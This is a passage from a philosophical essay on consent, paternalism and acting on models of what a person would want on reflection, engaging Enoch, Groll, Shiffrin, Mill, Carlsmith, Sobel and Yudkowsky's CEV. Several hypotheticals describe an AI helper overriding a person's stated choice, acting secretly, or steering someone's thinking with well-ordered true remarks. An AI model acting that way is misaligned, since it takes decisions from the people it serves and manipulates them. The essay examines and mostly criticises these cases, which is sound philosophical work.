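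Respecting someone's last word can take some interpretation. In an example Enoch takes from Railton, a composer seems to have made a mistake in writing out her score. Someone who corrects it may be respecting her decision about how the music should go. But if she insists that it isn't a mistake, changing the score doesn't respect her sovereignty, even if the change would be truer to her deepest aims. Similarly, handing Fred box B is rather like correcting a slip if he asked for A by mistake, but not if he has heard where the diamond is and still asks for A.

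### Sex and political authority

Sometimes sovereignty matters so much that other considerations hardly count. Enoch says that nobody can complete the sentence "She said no, but she would have consented if..." in a way that makes sex permissible. This holds even if she refused because of a feeling she would rather not have, although a similar fact about the man in the needle case made it less serious to override him.

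A transfusion also involves someone's body, so bodily integrity can't be the whole explanation for treating it differently from sex. Enoch points out that the doctor acts for the patient's benefit, and that in some medical cases it may be enough that the patient doesn't object. With sex, we may want a positive attitude, not just the absence of a negative one. Unconsciousness can therefore make a transfusion easier to justify, but not sex. He allows that there may be exceptions where the person hasn't refused, such as when someone in a long relationship wakes a partner with a touch that would require actual consent in other settings.

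US constitutional democracy, as Pozen and Levinson note, depends on the "consent of the governed". But many people have never consented to be governed, and some political theorists have appealed instead to what they would consent to if they were rational. Enoch imagines a dictatorship that rules in line with everybody's deep commitments. He counts this in its favour, but it is still a dictatorship because the people it governs have no say. He concludes that hypothetical consent can't make political authority legitimate.

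He supports this mainly by appealing to our reactions to such cases. Someone who thinks governments are legitimate because they serve people well could agree with him about hypothetical consent but not about what makes a government legitimate. But the example is a serious problem for anyone who would replace an election with a forecast of its result, because even if the forecast were perfect, the voters wouldn't have chosen their government.

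### Doing what people want because they want it

A helper can do exactly what someone wants and still fail to respect that person's will. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Daniel Groll (2012) imagines Bob, who has had a stroke and needs surgery to fit a feeding tube. Bob understands the risks and benefits, and refuses because he doesn't think the operation is worth the risk. His doctor tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob objects that "It was not your decision to make!", even though she did what he wanted because he wanted it.

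Groll says that the doctor treated Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning that she counted his refusal as one consideration about what was good for him, and it outweighed all the others. He thinks she should have treated it as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settles the matter and she should not weigh up what is good for him. Van Oosterum calls views of this kind an "exclusionary strategy", because they require the helper to leave certain reasons out of the decision.

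Groll explains the difference by comparing demands with claims about what is true. If I know a claim is false, an expert's endorsement gives me no reason to believe it. But I can have reason to obey a demand even if I know that obeying it will do no good. In the argument for acting on models, Fred's answer is like the expert's claim, in that it gives the helper no reason to act once the helper has better evidence, but if the decision is Fred's, his answer is more like a demand.

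Not everyone can make such a demand. Groll's second patient, Carl, needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly, but he is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make decisions of this kind. Someone else has to decide for him, and that person should still take his refusal seriously, since forcing surgery on him might do more harm than good and it may be good for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can. It is right to weigh Carl's refusal against other considerations, although it was wrong to weigh Bob's, and Carl's refusal may even outweigh all of them.

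A helper who feeds Fred's wishes into a model and does whatever comes out best for him is treating him like Carl, even when the result matches Fred's choice. The helper could instead always do whatever Fred would decide, whether or not it is good for him. That is closer to what Groll wants, but it has a problem when Fred hasn't decided anything. In another of Groll's examples, Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never considered whether he would want this. She can't treat his will as settling the matter, because he has no will about it.

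Groll also describes an Ernest who desperately wants Sabina's help but hasn't got round to asking for it. She pays without thinking about what he wants, so she does what he wants only by luck. An accurate model could remove the luck. If Sabina knew what Ernest already wanted and paid for that reason, she would be responding to a desire he actually has. Some philosophers think that a mental attitude is enough for consent. If they are right, a good enough model of Ernest's mind might even show that he already consents. But this helps only with attitudes that people already have, not with what they would come to want after learning more and thinking for longer.

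Groll doesn't think it is always wrong to weigh a competent person's wishes. Zella, who owns a company, bans trans fats from its cafeteria because her employees petition for the ban and persuade her that it would be good for them. She doesn't think she needs their permission, and it seems odd to say that she disrespects them. In his view, it matters whether the helper acts partly on the belief that the other person will judge badly. If so, the helper is open to the complaint that one person's judgement has replaced another's.

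### When the person cannot be reached

Even Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent can matter. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether he would agree to a transfusion. Dworkin explains that the man's will was already inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in those circumstances, so he loses nothing by not being consulted. If the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, the doctor can still appeal to what the man would have said at the time of the transfusion.

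Dworkin's explanation covers a prediction of what someone would say now if they could speak, which in Yudkowsky's terms is a short-distance extrapolation. It doesn't obviously cover a prediction of what they would say after years of study, because their will isn't yet inclined that way.

Being unable to ask someone is also different from having asked and disliked the answer. Enoch says that if the conscious man who is afraid of needles suddenly passes out, the main problem with giving him the transfusion has been solved. That seems hasty, since the man has just refused. Groll holds that wishes people state while competent still bind those who later decide for them, so if Bob passed out a minute after refusing the feeding tube, his doctor still couldn't fit it. If passing out cancelled a refusal, a doctor could get around a frightened patient's refusal by waiting for him to pass out. If instead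 the man's fear made him incompetent to refuse, his refusal didn't settle the matter while he was awake either.

Where the person has said nothing, there may be more than one thing to predict. Enoch describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is deeply committed to refusing transfusions but would give in and ask for one if he were about to die. If he is awake and asks, Enoch thinks the doctor should give it to him. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch admits that he doesn't know which should win. A perfect model of this man would describe the conflict accurately and leave the doctor with the same problem. (The use of software to predict such patients' wishes raises further disputes.)

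A helper could also get permission afterwards. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Eric Chwang argues that if consent given before an action can make it permissible, so can consent given later, which might justify some research on emergency patients. If he is right, a prediction that someone will consent later can make it reasonable to act now. But the permission still comes from the later consent, not the prediction. The helper might not get that consent, and has to tell the person what happened.

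It also matters how long the person will be out of reach. In Enoch's version of Mill's bridge, I stop you from crossing because we don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived. That could justify holding you until the interpreter comes and explains the danger, but not for the rest of the day, even if I am sure you would agree with me.

### Permission given in advance

People can also use their last word to hand a decision over. Fred might say, "If you're sure which box I'd want, just bring it." The helper may then act on a prediction, because Fred has given permission. Groll suggests that presents ordinarily work like this. Friends have tacit permission to buy each other things, but someone can lose it by insisting on giving a friend presents that the friend hates or resents, in the belief that they are good for the friend.

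Someone who lets an assistant act on predictions of what they would agree to should make clear whether the permission still holds when a prediction is wrong. Karamvir Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two ways of putting conditions on consent. People can limit what they consent to, as when Fred lets an assistant order his groceries but not sell his car. They can also make the consent itself depend on a condition. Suppose Fred says that the assistant may sell the car if he would agree to the price. If the assistant's model wrongly predicts that he would, the assistant has no permission to sell. But if Fred says that the assistant may sell the car whenever *the model predicts* that he would agree, the assistant has permission even when the prediction is wrong.

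A standing permission counts only if Fred has actually given it. A helper can't predict that Fred would agree to have all his choices predicted and then treat him as if he had agreed, because he hasn't given that permission either. Fred must also be able to withdraw the permission, which is difficult if the helper acts without his knowledge, like the one who quietly moved the diamond.

Even actual consent may not be enough. Enoch points out that handing a robber your wallet, even enthusiastically, doesn't give the robber a right to it, and that people sometimes consent to their own oppression. Fred's consent to being governed by predictions would be similarly suspect if he gave it because all the alternatives were terrible. But if he agreed freely and knows how the arrangement works, someone who cares about his sovereignty has good reason to let the helper use the model.

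### When the idealised self wants to be asked

Enoch reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. An absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without his actual consent. If you consider only how he would answer, you will correctly predict that he would say yes, but wrongly conclude that you may take the book.

Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to ask what an ideal adviser would want other people to do to the actual person, as in Railton's theory. The colleague's adviser would presumably want you to ask before taking the book. Enoch also finds it very plausible that people's ideal advisers wouldn't want them to have sex without actually consenting, because some of our deepest commitments about sex concern who gets to decide.

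But this protects people only where the model predicts that they would want to be asked, as with Fred's wish to choose his own box. Enoch says it isn't at all clear that an ideal adviser would give the same answer about other infringements of bodily integrity. The salt is a harder case still, because the father's ideal adviser might well tell his daughter to keep it from him, since he will grumble for a minute and live longer. On Enoch's view, the father should still be the one to decide.

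There are also people who would prefer not to be asked. Enoch mentions a patient who deeply wants to survive and to receive a transfusion, but believes her religion forbids her to *consent* to one. If the doctor asks, she has to say no. A doctor who knew this in advance would arguably serve her better by not asking. Enoch isn't sure what to say about the case, but it is a problem for anyone who thinks asking is always the respectful thing to do.

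### What a defender of models can accept

Someone who favors acting on models can accept much of this case, including that people's answers matter as more than evidence and that people sometimes have to decide for themselves. They can still use a model when someone is unconscious or has given permission in advance, when they need to know someone's deep commitments, and when they are deciding what advice to give.

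Defenders of models can also say that sovereignty isn't always the most important thing. Enoch leaves open whether the doctor may give the conscious Christian Scientist a transfusion to save her life. Defenders could agree that overriding people wrongs them in one respect but argue that it is justified when their lives are at stake. The disagreement is then about how much weight to give sovereignty, and a more accurate prediction of what the patient would want on reflection wouldn't settle it.

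A deeper disagreement is about why sovereignty matters. Enoch considers whether only non-alienation matters in itself, and sovereignty matters because people who have the last word usually live according to their own commitments. If so, a sufficiently accurate model could weaken the case for asking, because people could live according to their commitments without having the last word, but if sovereignty matters independently, no improvement in the model would weaken that case. He doesn't decide between these views in the article.

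He also concedes that having sovereignty is very close to having the power to consent, so a sceptic may complain that one can't do much to explain the other. Groll likewise says it is a hard question why we shouldn't intervene when a competent person really is about to choose badly, and that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy.

Without such an account, the case for actual decisions depends heavily on examples, some more persuasive than others. It is very hard to believe that an accurate prediction could replace consent to sex, and nearly as hard to believe it could replace a vote. The salt example is less clear. Someone could think the daughter does nothing wrong, or nothing that matters much, and still insist on actual consent in the other two cases. They would then have to say which decisions are like sex and voting and which are like the salt.

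## The objection that such a model does the person's thinking for them

Suppose Fred has agreed to let a helper act on predictions about him, understands the arrangement, and can end it whenever he likes. The helper's model is excellent, and Fred ends up with the job, the friends and the boxes he would have chosen after years of reflection. Someone might still object that the model did the reflecting and Fred didn't do any.

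This complaint came up in online arguments about CEV. One participant disliked the idea that an AI would "substitute its judgment for mine simply because it believes it is wiser." A defender answered that the AI would have no judgement of its own to impose. If it could work out what a wiser version of us would say, the defender wrote, "it substitutes that person's judgement for ours."

The defender meant this to be reassuring, and Fred's wiser self does seem to have a better claim to run Fred's life than a stranger has. But the answer concedes that there is a substitution. The same defender said that if people saw no point in trying to prevent death, the thing to do would be to teach them to reason better and then ask again. An AI could simulate the whole education instead, which would save a lot of time. But people who went through the real education would come out having learned something.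 People whose education the AI merely simulated would know no more than before, and would have to live with what the imaginary graduates decided. (Another participant pointed out that somebody else would have sent the pupils to church.)

This objection is separate from any complaint about sovereignty, meaning who has the last word. A king who signs whatever his ministers put in front of him has the last word but does no thinking, while a juror outvoted by the other eleven may have thought harder than any of them. If Fred has kept the last word, anyone raising the objection has to say what else he has lost, and Mill, Seana Shiffrin and Joe Carlsmith suggest different things.

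### Mill on faculties that need exercise

Mill answers this in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*. He agrees that it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born, and he wants young people to benefit from what others have found out. But he thinks an adult should "use and interpret experience in his own way" and work out which parts of it apply to his own circumstances and character.

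Mill gives three reasons to choose for ourselves rather than simply follow custom. The experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. The custom may suit most people but not the person following it. And even if it is good and does suit them, they don't develop by following it merely because it is the custom. Mill thinks people exercise their judgement, and even their moral preferences, only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

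An accurate model of Fred would deal with the problems of narrow experience and poor fit, since it takes account of the relevant facts and is a model of Fred in particular. But it wouldn't get Fred to exercise his own judgment. It might even be worse for him than custom, because a model that is always right would never provoke him into thinking. Custom is vague and sometimes silly, so people who follow it still have to decide how to apply it, and its failures occasionally make them think.

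Whether people's judgement does weaken is an empirical question, and Mill relies mainly on the comparison with muscles. In *Free to Optimize*, written after the CEV paper, Yudkowsky similarly observes that some parents help their children so much that the children don't become strong. He says someone with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do, but not much need to do them. He adds that not every such child turns out this way and that genes matter too. This evidence is casual and concerns motivation more than judgement.

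The comparison with muscles also suggests a reply, since someone who takes the lift at work can still go running in the evening. Fred could let the model choose his insurance and groceries, and use the time to think about whether to forgive his brother. If judgement is a general ability, he may get more practice this way. If it is a collection of separate skills, he will lose the ones he stops using, but he may not miss being able to compare insurance policies. So Mill's argument is a good reason not to hand over most of one's choices, or the ones that teach people most, but it gives little reason to object to any particular substitution.

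A helper could also take Mill's point into account. An accurate model should pick up any wish Fred has to keep his judgement in good condition, just as it should pick up his wish to choose his own box, and the helper should then leave him enough choices to practise on. Mill would probably still be dissatisfied, because he thinks using one's judgement is part of what makes a human life worth living, as well as a way to get good results. The helper can give this as much weight as Mill does, but Fred can use his judgement only if the helper lets him choose.

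### Shiffrin on replacing someone's judgement

In her 2000 account of paternalism, the legal philosopher Shiffrin argues that paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because they think their own is better. She considers this disrespectful even if the other person benefits, so her objection doesn't depend on any harm to Fred.

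On this account, the paternalist doesn't have to be acting for the other person's good. Suppose a woman has written a speech for her sister's wedding, and a friend who is a better writer opens the file the night before and improves the jokes. The speech is a great success, but the woman can still reasonably be annoyed. It makes little difference whether her friend wanted to save her from embarrassment or give the bride a nicer evening, because in both cases the friend decided that the speech was too important to leave to the woman whose speech it was.

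Shiffrin developed this account while writing about contract law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract because its terms are grossly one-sided, and critics call this paternalistic. Shiffrin replies that the court may simply be unwilling to help one party exploit the other, and doesn't have to believe that anyone judged their own interests badly. Likewise, Fred's helper can refuse to help him kill Steve without claiming to know better than Fred how he should live.

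A defender of CEV would say that a helper with a good model of Fred is applying Fred's judgement, not its own. This is convincing in simple cases, such as when Fred always turns down invitations to golf and his assistant turns down another one. It is less convincing when the model predicts a judgement that Fred hasn't made and would make only after years of education. The helper then sets aside what Fred thinks now as not good enough, and Fred may still object even though the replacement came from someone who resembles him.

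A defender might also say that we are all children compared with a sufficiently advanced AI, and that making decisions for children isn't disrespectful. Shiffrin does exempt children, since she thinks paternalism involves treating competent adults as if they were children. But a man of average intelligence keeps control of his bank account even if his neighbor is far more intelligent, because whether someone counts as a competent adult doesn't depend on who else is around.

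Shiffrin's version doesn't seem to apply to Fred as this section first described him. If Fred has decided that the model is better than he is at choosing jobs, and has asked the helper to use it, the helper isn't taking over anything, because Fred used his own judgement when he delegated. If he changed his mind about one job and the helper replied that he had already agreed to the arrangement, that would be somewhat disrespectful, but this objection is very close to the complaint about sovereignty. So Shiffrin explains what is wrong with imposing a model's conclusions on people, but Mill's argument better explains what people may lose when they accept those conclusions willingly.

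### Carlsmith on creating oneself

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the view that idealised preferences determine what is valuable for a person. This has been roughly his own best guess about the nature of value, but he thinks that people who hold it can make themselves too passive. They come to regard what they would want on reflection as a standard that already exists, and treat every choice as an attempt to conform to it.

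Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a theory on which you should do whatever you would do if you had full information. Suppose you now have full information and want to know what to do. According to the theory, you should do whatever you would do in exactly this situation. But you would try to do what you should, so you are back where you started. You can escape this circle by simply choosing something, and whatever you choose will be right according to the theory. But someone who has only ever tried to match a better-informed self won't know how to make such a choice. Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

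This is a limited argument against idealised preferences in general, as Carlsmith mostly acknowledges. A theory about what an informed person would *desire* can avoid the loop, because people can have desires without having decided to have them. Railton's and Brandt's theories are largely of this kind. Carlsmith also says he hasn't worked out how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary, though he is moderately optimistic that it can.

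His other example, which doesn't depend on the loop, is a friend who was upset by the thought that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject this self, along with the parts of himself that would produce it. If he would become a Voldemort under conditions he had considered ideal, that is just another fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. A defender of extrapolation could say that a properly designed procedure would have taken the friend's horror into account from the beginning. Perhaps, but then the modeller has decided how much the horror counts, and the friend might have expected to decide that himself.

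How much this objection matters depends on what the model is correcting. When Alfred learns that his puppy is an unconscious robot, he loses a false belief, and it would be strange to complain that he should have created the answer himself. Fred's choice between a diamond and his grandmother's letters is different, because by choosing he may settle how much the letters mean to him, and become a little more the sort of person who keeps old letters or the sort who doesn't. If a helper correctly predicts that he would choose the diamond and gets rid of the letters, Fred has the outcome he would have chosen, but he hasn't become someone who chose to give up the letters.

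Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers, and the choice of which ones to follow is his. He often imagines a "ghost" version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, consulting anyone who ever lived, and building a whole civilisation to work out what is valuable. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to it. As the ghosts became harder to understand, his confidence would fade, and deciding whether to trust them would become less like discovering something and more like making a choice of his own.

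Under Carlsmith's argument, Fred can follow the model as long as following it remains his choice. But the argument counts against a helper who thinks the model has already settled what Fred values, and against Fred if he starts to think so too.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky is quite sympathetic to the objection. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. He also addresses several forms of the objection in the questions and answers at the end of his CEV paper.

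One correspondent, Samantha Atkins, complained that even a successful CEV would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not, and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted CEV to provide "a breathing space to grow up", and didn't expect people to live under it forever. He also argued that humanity would still be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level", because the AI's programmers and their donors are human and intended it to fix things. This second argument is rather weak, because some people building an AI to solve humanity's problems doesn't mean that everyone else did their own thinking.

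The idea of a breathing space is more promising, because it limits how much thinking the model does. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide emergency first aid to civilisation without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. He also expects that as people become wiser, their decisions will conflict less with their volitions, until their direct votes can take over. But people who get used to an excellent helper may mature more slowly than he expects, and if Mill is right that judgement develops through exercise, the help could prolong their need for it.

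Yudkowsky also says that people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated volitions for answers. Otherwise they may one day ask and be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." This limit on what a model can do resembles Carlsmith's loop. If Fred's only method of thinking about a question is to consult the model, the model has to predict what Fred would conclude by consulting it. The model can be useful to Fred only if he has some other way of thinking for it to extrapolate.

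Yudkowsky feels no obligation to change his own mind if he disagrees with CEV, and he suspects that the system should say nothing to people who disagree with it. He thinks arguing with one's own extrapolated volition is silly and harmful, because it means inventing reasons to reject a good answer. He also guesses that it would hurt people if CEV argued with them or even showed them its reasoning. He says people obey imaginary gods that give them orders, and he would prefer a real CEV that will "shut up and help".

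### Whether a silent model is better

One advantage of a silent model is that people can't ask it what to think. If CEV prevented plagues but never expressed an opinion, philosophers would have as much to debate as before.

But helping someone secretly can also make the problem worse. When the helper moves the diamond into box A without telling Fred, he exercises his judgement but learns the wrong lesson, because his bad guess turned out well. If this keeps happening, he will go on choosing without getting better at it.

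In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considers a very powerful AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, so it gives you $250, and you go on to make the rest. If it had predicted that you would do nothing all year, it would have given you the whole million. You would have ended up with a million dollars either way, so it is unclear how far you were steering your own life, even though you seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself.

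Now suppose the AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 no matter what you do, and you earn your $999,750 on top of it. You have received four thousand times as much help, but the AI has interfered less with your control over the outcome, because every dollar you earn adds a dollar to your total. One reader of the essay suggested that the clearest way to put this is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard.

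Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the AI could keep people trying by concealing how reliable its help is, because people can want to steer their own lives and not merely to believe that they do. He suggests improving the rules of the world and then leaving people alone. People understand that gravity, for example, doesn't adjust itself to individuals, so they don't pray for it to ignore their aeroplane. They learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly. In the 2004 paper he had similarly suggested, though only as a guess, a few background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time and that wouldn't optimise every detail of their lives.

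These rules seem to conflict with his wish for a silent CEV, but people could know the rules without knowing the reasoning behind them, as they do with gravity. Nobody chose gravity, though, and if a system chose these rules based on its prediction of what we would want, we might reasonably want to see that prediction, if only to check it. Without seeing it, people can think for themselves about how to live under the rules, but not about whether they are the right rules.

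### Deferring to one's own reflection

Many people find it odd to accept a moral view just because somebody else holds it, even somebody reliable. Alison Hills defended this feeling in 2009. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to realise that it raises moral questions. Without thinking about them any further, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she doesn't understand *why* it is wrong, so she can't explain it or work out what to think about leather shoes. Hills thinks we have good reason to aim at this understanding, which we can't get by simply taking someone's word.

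Enoch, whose work on consent emphasizes the importance of people having the last word, defended moral deference in 2014. He imagines having to decide whether to support a war when he knows from experience that a friend is a better judge of wars than he is. If he relies on his own judgement, he increases the risk of supporting an unjust war, and other people will suffer for it. He accepts that deferring has a drawback, but argues that it would be self-indulgent to put others at greater risk for the sake of one's own moral achievement. This is consistent with his views on sovereignty, since someone who defers to a friend still makes the decision.

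If Eleanor consults a model of her own reflection instead of a friend, she doesn't have to wonder whether her adviser has different values, because the model is supposed to start from hers. But this doesn't give her the understanding that Hills thinks she lacks. If she learns only that she would oppose eating meat after ten years' thought, she still can't explain what is wrong with it or decide about the shoes.

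Eleanor has never had the thoughts that the model attributes to her, so relying on it differs from trusting her own earlier thinking. A mathematician who relies on a theorem she proved years ago may have forgotten the proof, but she once understood it and can probably find her notes. Eleanor is more like someone who trusts a friend, and she may have less evidence that the trust is justified. Enoch knows how his friend's earlier judgements turned out, but nobody has seen what Eleanor would conclude after ten years of reflection. She could test the model on smaller questions by thinking them through first and then comparing answers, but this would be weaker evidence about questions that need ten years.

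Enoch's argument is also strongest when other people are at risk. If a model predicts that Fred would be horrified to have killed Steve, Fred should not wait until he understands why before acting on the prediction, because it would be odd to risk Steve's life for the sake of working it out on his own. When Fred is choosing a career, the main risk is to himself, and he can decide to accept some risk of a worse career for that reason.

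### Delegation, reasons and verdicts

Defenders of models can reply that people delegate their thinking all the time. They take medicines they couldn't evaluate and follow recipes they couldn't have invented, and Mill himself says that it would be absurd to start from nothing. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all delegation, but doctors and cooks are usually experts on medicine and food, and leave people to say what they want from them. People less often delegate the question of what they want. They sometimes do it in a marriage ("ask my wife whether I'd enjoy it"), though the questions are usually small and the husband can disagree with her answer afterwards.

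A better reply is that a model doesn't have to give verdicts. The helper could tell Fred that he seems to hate Steve, and remind him that he thinks hatred is never a reason to kill, instead of telling him that he would oppose killing Steve. Fred can then think about this and perhaps reject it. He gets the exercise that Mill wanted people to have and a chance at the understanding that Hills values, and the decision remains his, as Shiffrin and Carlsmith would want. This takes him longer than hearing a verdict would, but the point of the objection is that he should spend some time thinking.

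Giving reasons works best when the reasons are fairly short. If Fred would need years of study to follow them, he must either study or take the conclusion on trust. A helper with an excellent model of Fred might also know which true remarks, in which order, would persuade him of almost anything. Fred would then feel that he had thought it through, when the helper had planned most of his thoughts. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and it isn't obvious whether the novel would give him an insight or brainwash him. Fred would be safer if he could choose what to ask about and hear the opposing case.

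Finally, many choices aren't worth making oneself. Yudkowsky says in *Free to Optimize* that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI cured it. He cares about doing things himself when the doing is part of what he wants. Fred may want a clean kitchen without wanting to clean it, but if he wants to have written a novel himself, a model can't write it for him. These preferences differ between people, and some enjoy cleaning. A helper can usually find out which choices Fred wants to keep by asking him, without an elaborate extrapolation.

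## Whether idealised preferences are definite enough to be modelled

A model of what Fred would want on reflection can be accurate only if there is a fact about what that is. Fred won't actually get fifty years of extra thought, so the fact has to be about what he would want if he did. Both sides have mostly assumed so far that such a fact exists. Some philosophers doubt it, at least for many of the questions people care about most. If they are right, more data and computing power wouldn't make a model accurate on those questions, because there would be nothing for it to match.

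This is different from the fact being hard to find. A coin that has rolled under the sofa is lying heads up or tails up even though nobody has looked. But if nobody tossed the coin, there may be no answer to how it would have landed. Yudkowsky's measure of spread covers uncertainty about where a given procedure would lead, but the sceptics doubt that anything determines which procedure to use, or that the person it produced could still speak for Fred.

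### Living every life

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy confronts a person's desires with the facts, as vividly as possible. Velleman objects, in his article on Brandt, that facts don't have a single most vivid form. Suppose a man is deciding whether to go on eating veal. He could read about how the calf lived, look at photographs or study a table of figures, and the same facts might affect his appetite quite differently each time. Even if he did all three, the effect might depend on which he did last.

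The order matters even more if being informed means knowing what a life is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this requirement makes the approach unworkable. An informed adviser would have to experience all the lives open to a person, and Sobel considers two ways this could happen.

An adviser who lives the lives one after another and remembers them all can't experience some of them accurately, because those lives depend on not having lived others. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who arrives at the farm remembering forty other lives won't find out what the farm is like for that person. If the farm came third instead of forty-first, the adviser might get a different wrong impression.

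Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. This stops earlier lives from affecting how the adviser experiences later ones, but the adviser may then remember being a farmer who thought farming was best and a musician who thought the same about music. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer gwern, lists some replies. One is that an algorithm could weigh the conflicting verdicts, though nobody has specified it. Another is that a fully informed person would agree with himself at every stage, but Sobel doubts this.

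Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, thinks that comparing the lives a person could lead may be incoherent. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains the problem by contrasting a choice of lives with a choice of ice cream. Someone choosing between licorice and peach keeps the same tastes whichever they eat, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or suppress them. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that no personality was left to prefer one to the other.

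Rosati also argues that the adviser may be too unlike the person to speak for them. If someone freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser may want her to stop, because the adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort in order to understand it. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what this empathetic stranger wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel makes the related point that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

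Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, largely agrees with Sobel and adds that learning enough might take many lifetimes. Requiring only the knowledge available in a person's own day would make what is good for them depend implausibly on the state of science at the time. gwern answers that Loeb, like Sobel, treats human limits as if they applied to any possible adviser.

Defenders can also deny that the adviser has to live the lives. Anton Tupa argued in his 2006 thesis, which gwern discusses, that an adviser could judge a life well enough from facts about it. This would suit a computer model, which could then judge a life without having lived it. But if the model is to predict how *Fred* would react to those facts, it has to present them to its simulated Fred in some way, so Velleman's problem still applies.

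Norlin is right that Rosati doesn't prove the ideal adviser impossible. Her arguments are also aimed at an adviser who knows everything. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the theory if "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing. This seems the best reply for a defender, but somebody then has to decide how much more than Fred the adviser must know. An adviser who knows only slightly more is still recognisably Fred. Letting the adviser know everything would avoid that decision, but the adviser might then have very little in common with him.

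### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith worries about this decision. He contrasts people with a robot built to make paperclips, whose goal is stored in one place in its code. An engineer could make the robot smarter and then check that the goal was still there. People's wants, beliefs and habits are mixed together, so there is no separate record of what Fred wants to check an improved Fred against.

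No procedure for idealising preferences is clearly best for everybody. Full information is the obvious candidate, because it leaves nothing more to learn. But if what Fred knows today doesn't tell him how to weigh loyalty against ambition, knowing more might not either. Other popular ingredients, such as calmness and empathy, already involve value judgements, and Fred could reasonably ask why a calmer version of him should decide whom he loves.

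Perhaps Fred's own views should determine the procedure. Yudkowsky takes this approach when he requires every step to start from the person's existing standards. This rules out the potted plant, but Fred may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about everything else. He may also favour a way of reflecting that ends inquiry early and locks in a mistake. And if his method required him to give up something he loves, he might conclude that the method was flawed.

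Using the procedure Fred would choose if he were wiser requires a standard of wisdom, which the procedure was supposed to provide. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote on the best voting system and using the best voting system to count it. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself is too weak a test, since a thoroughly brainwashed man may approve of his brainwashing.

Even a good procedure has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of Fred think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a million and might catch an error the ten missed. In practice, a helper can stop when more thinking isn't worth the trouble. But on the view Carlsmith is examining, the procedure's result *makes* things valuable for Fred, so an arbitrary stopping point would make his values arbitrary too.

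None of this would matter if all the sensible procedures gave the same result. Carlsmith allows that they might, but his example from ordinary life gives some reason for doubt. You meet someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, you move to Delaware with her, and before long you are reading Seneca and spending your evenings with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you would have come to value other things. Whether centuries of reflection would remove the effects of such accidents or add to them is an untested empirical question. So the sceptics have shown that a definite answer isn't guaranteed, but they haven't shown that none exists.

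### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices raise a problem even if every procedure converges at any given time. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* distinguishes *limited* preferences, which rank situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, from *extended* preferences, which also rank having different tastes and values. For example, two food lovers may enjoy exactly the same dishes, but one would happily trade his love of fine dining for a love of music and the other wouldn't.

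Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences matter a great deal, because someone who didn't care what he cared about could hardly be committed to a friend or a cause. His main example is a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's values and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve measures the artist's preferences on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome, being a struggling artist with a banker's values, to 1 for the best, being a successful artist with an artist's values. The artist would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives the successful banker's life only 0.3, though he would give it 1 if he became that banker.

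| Life | Score by the artist's values | Score by the banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist, with an artist's values | 0.8 | not needed here |
| Successful banker, with a banker's values | 0.3 | 1 |

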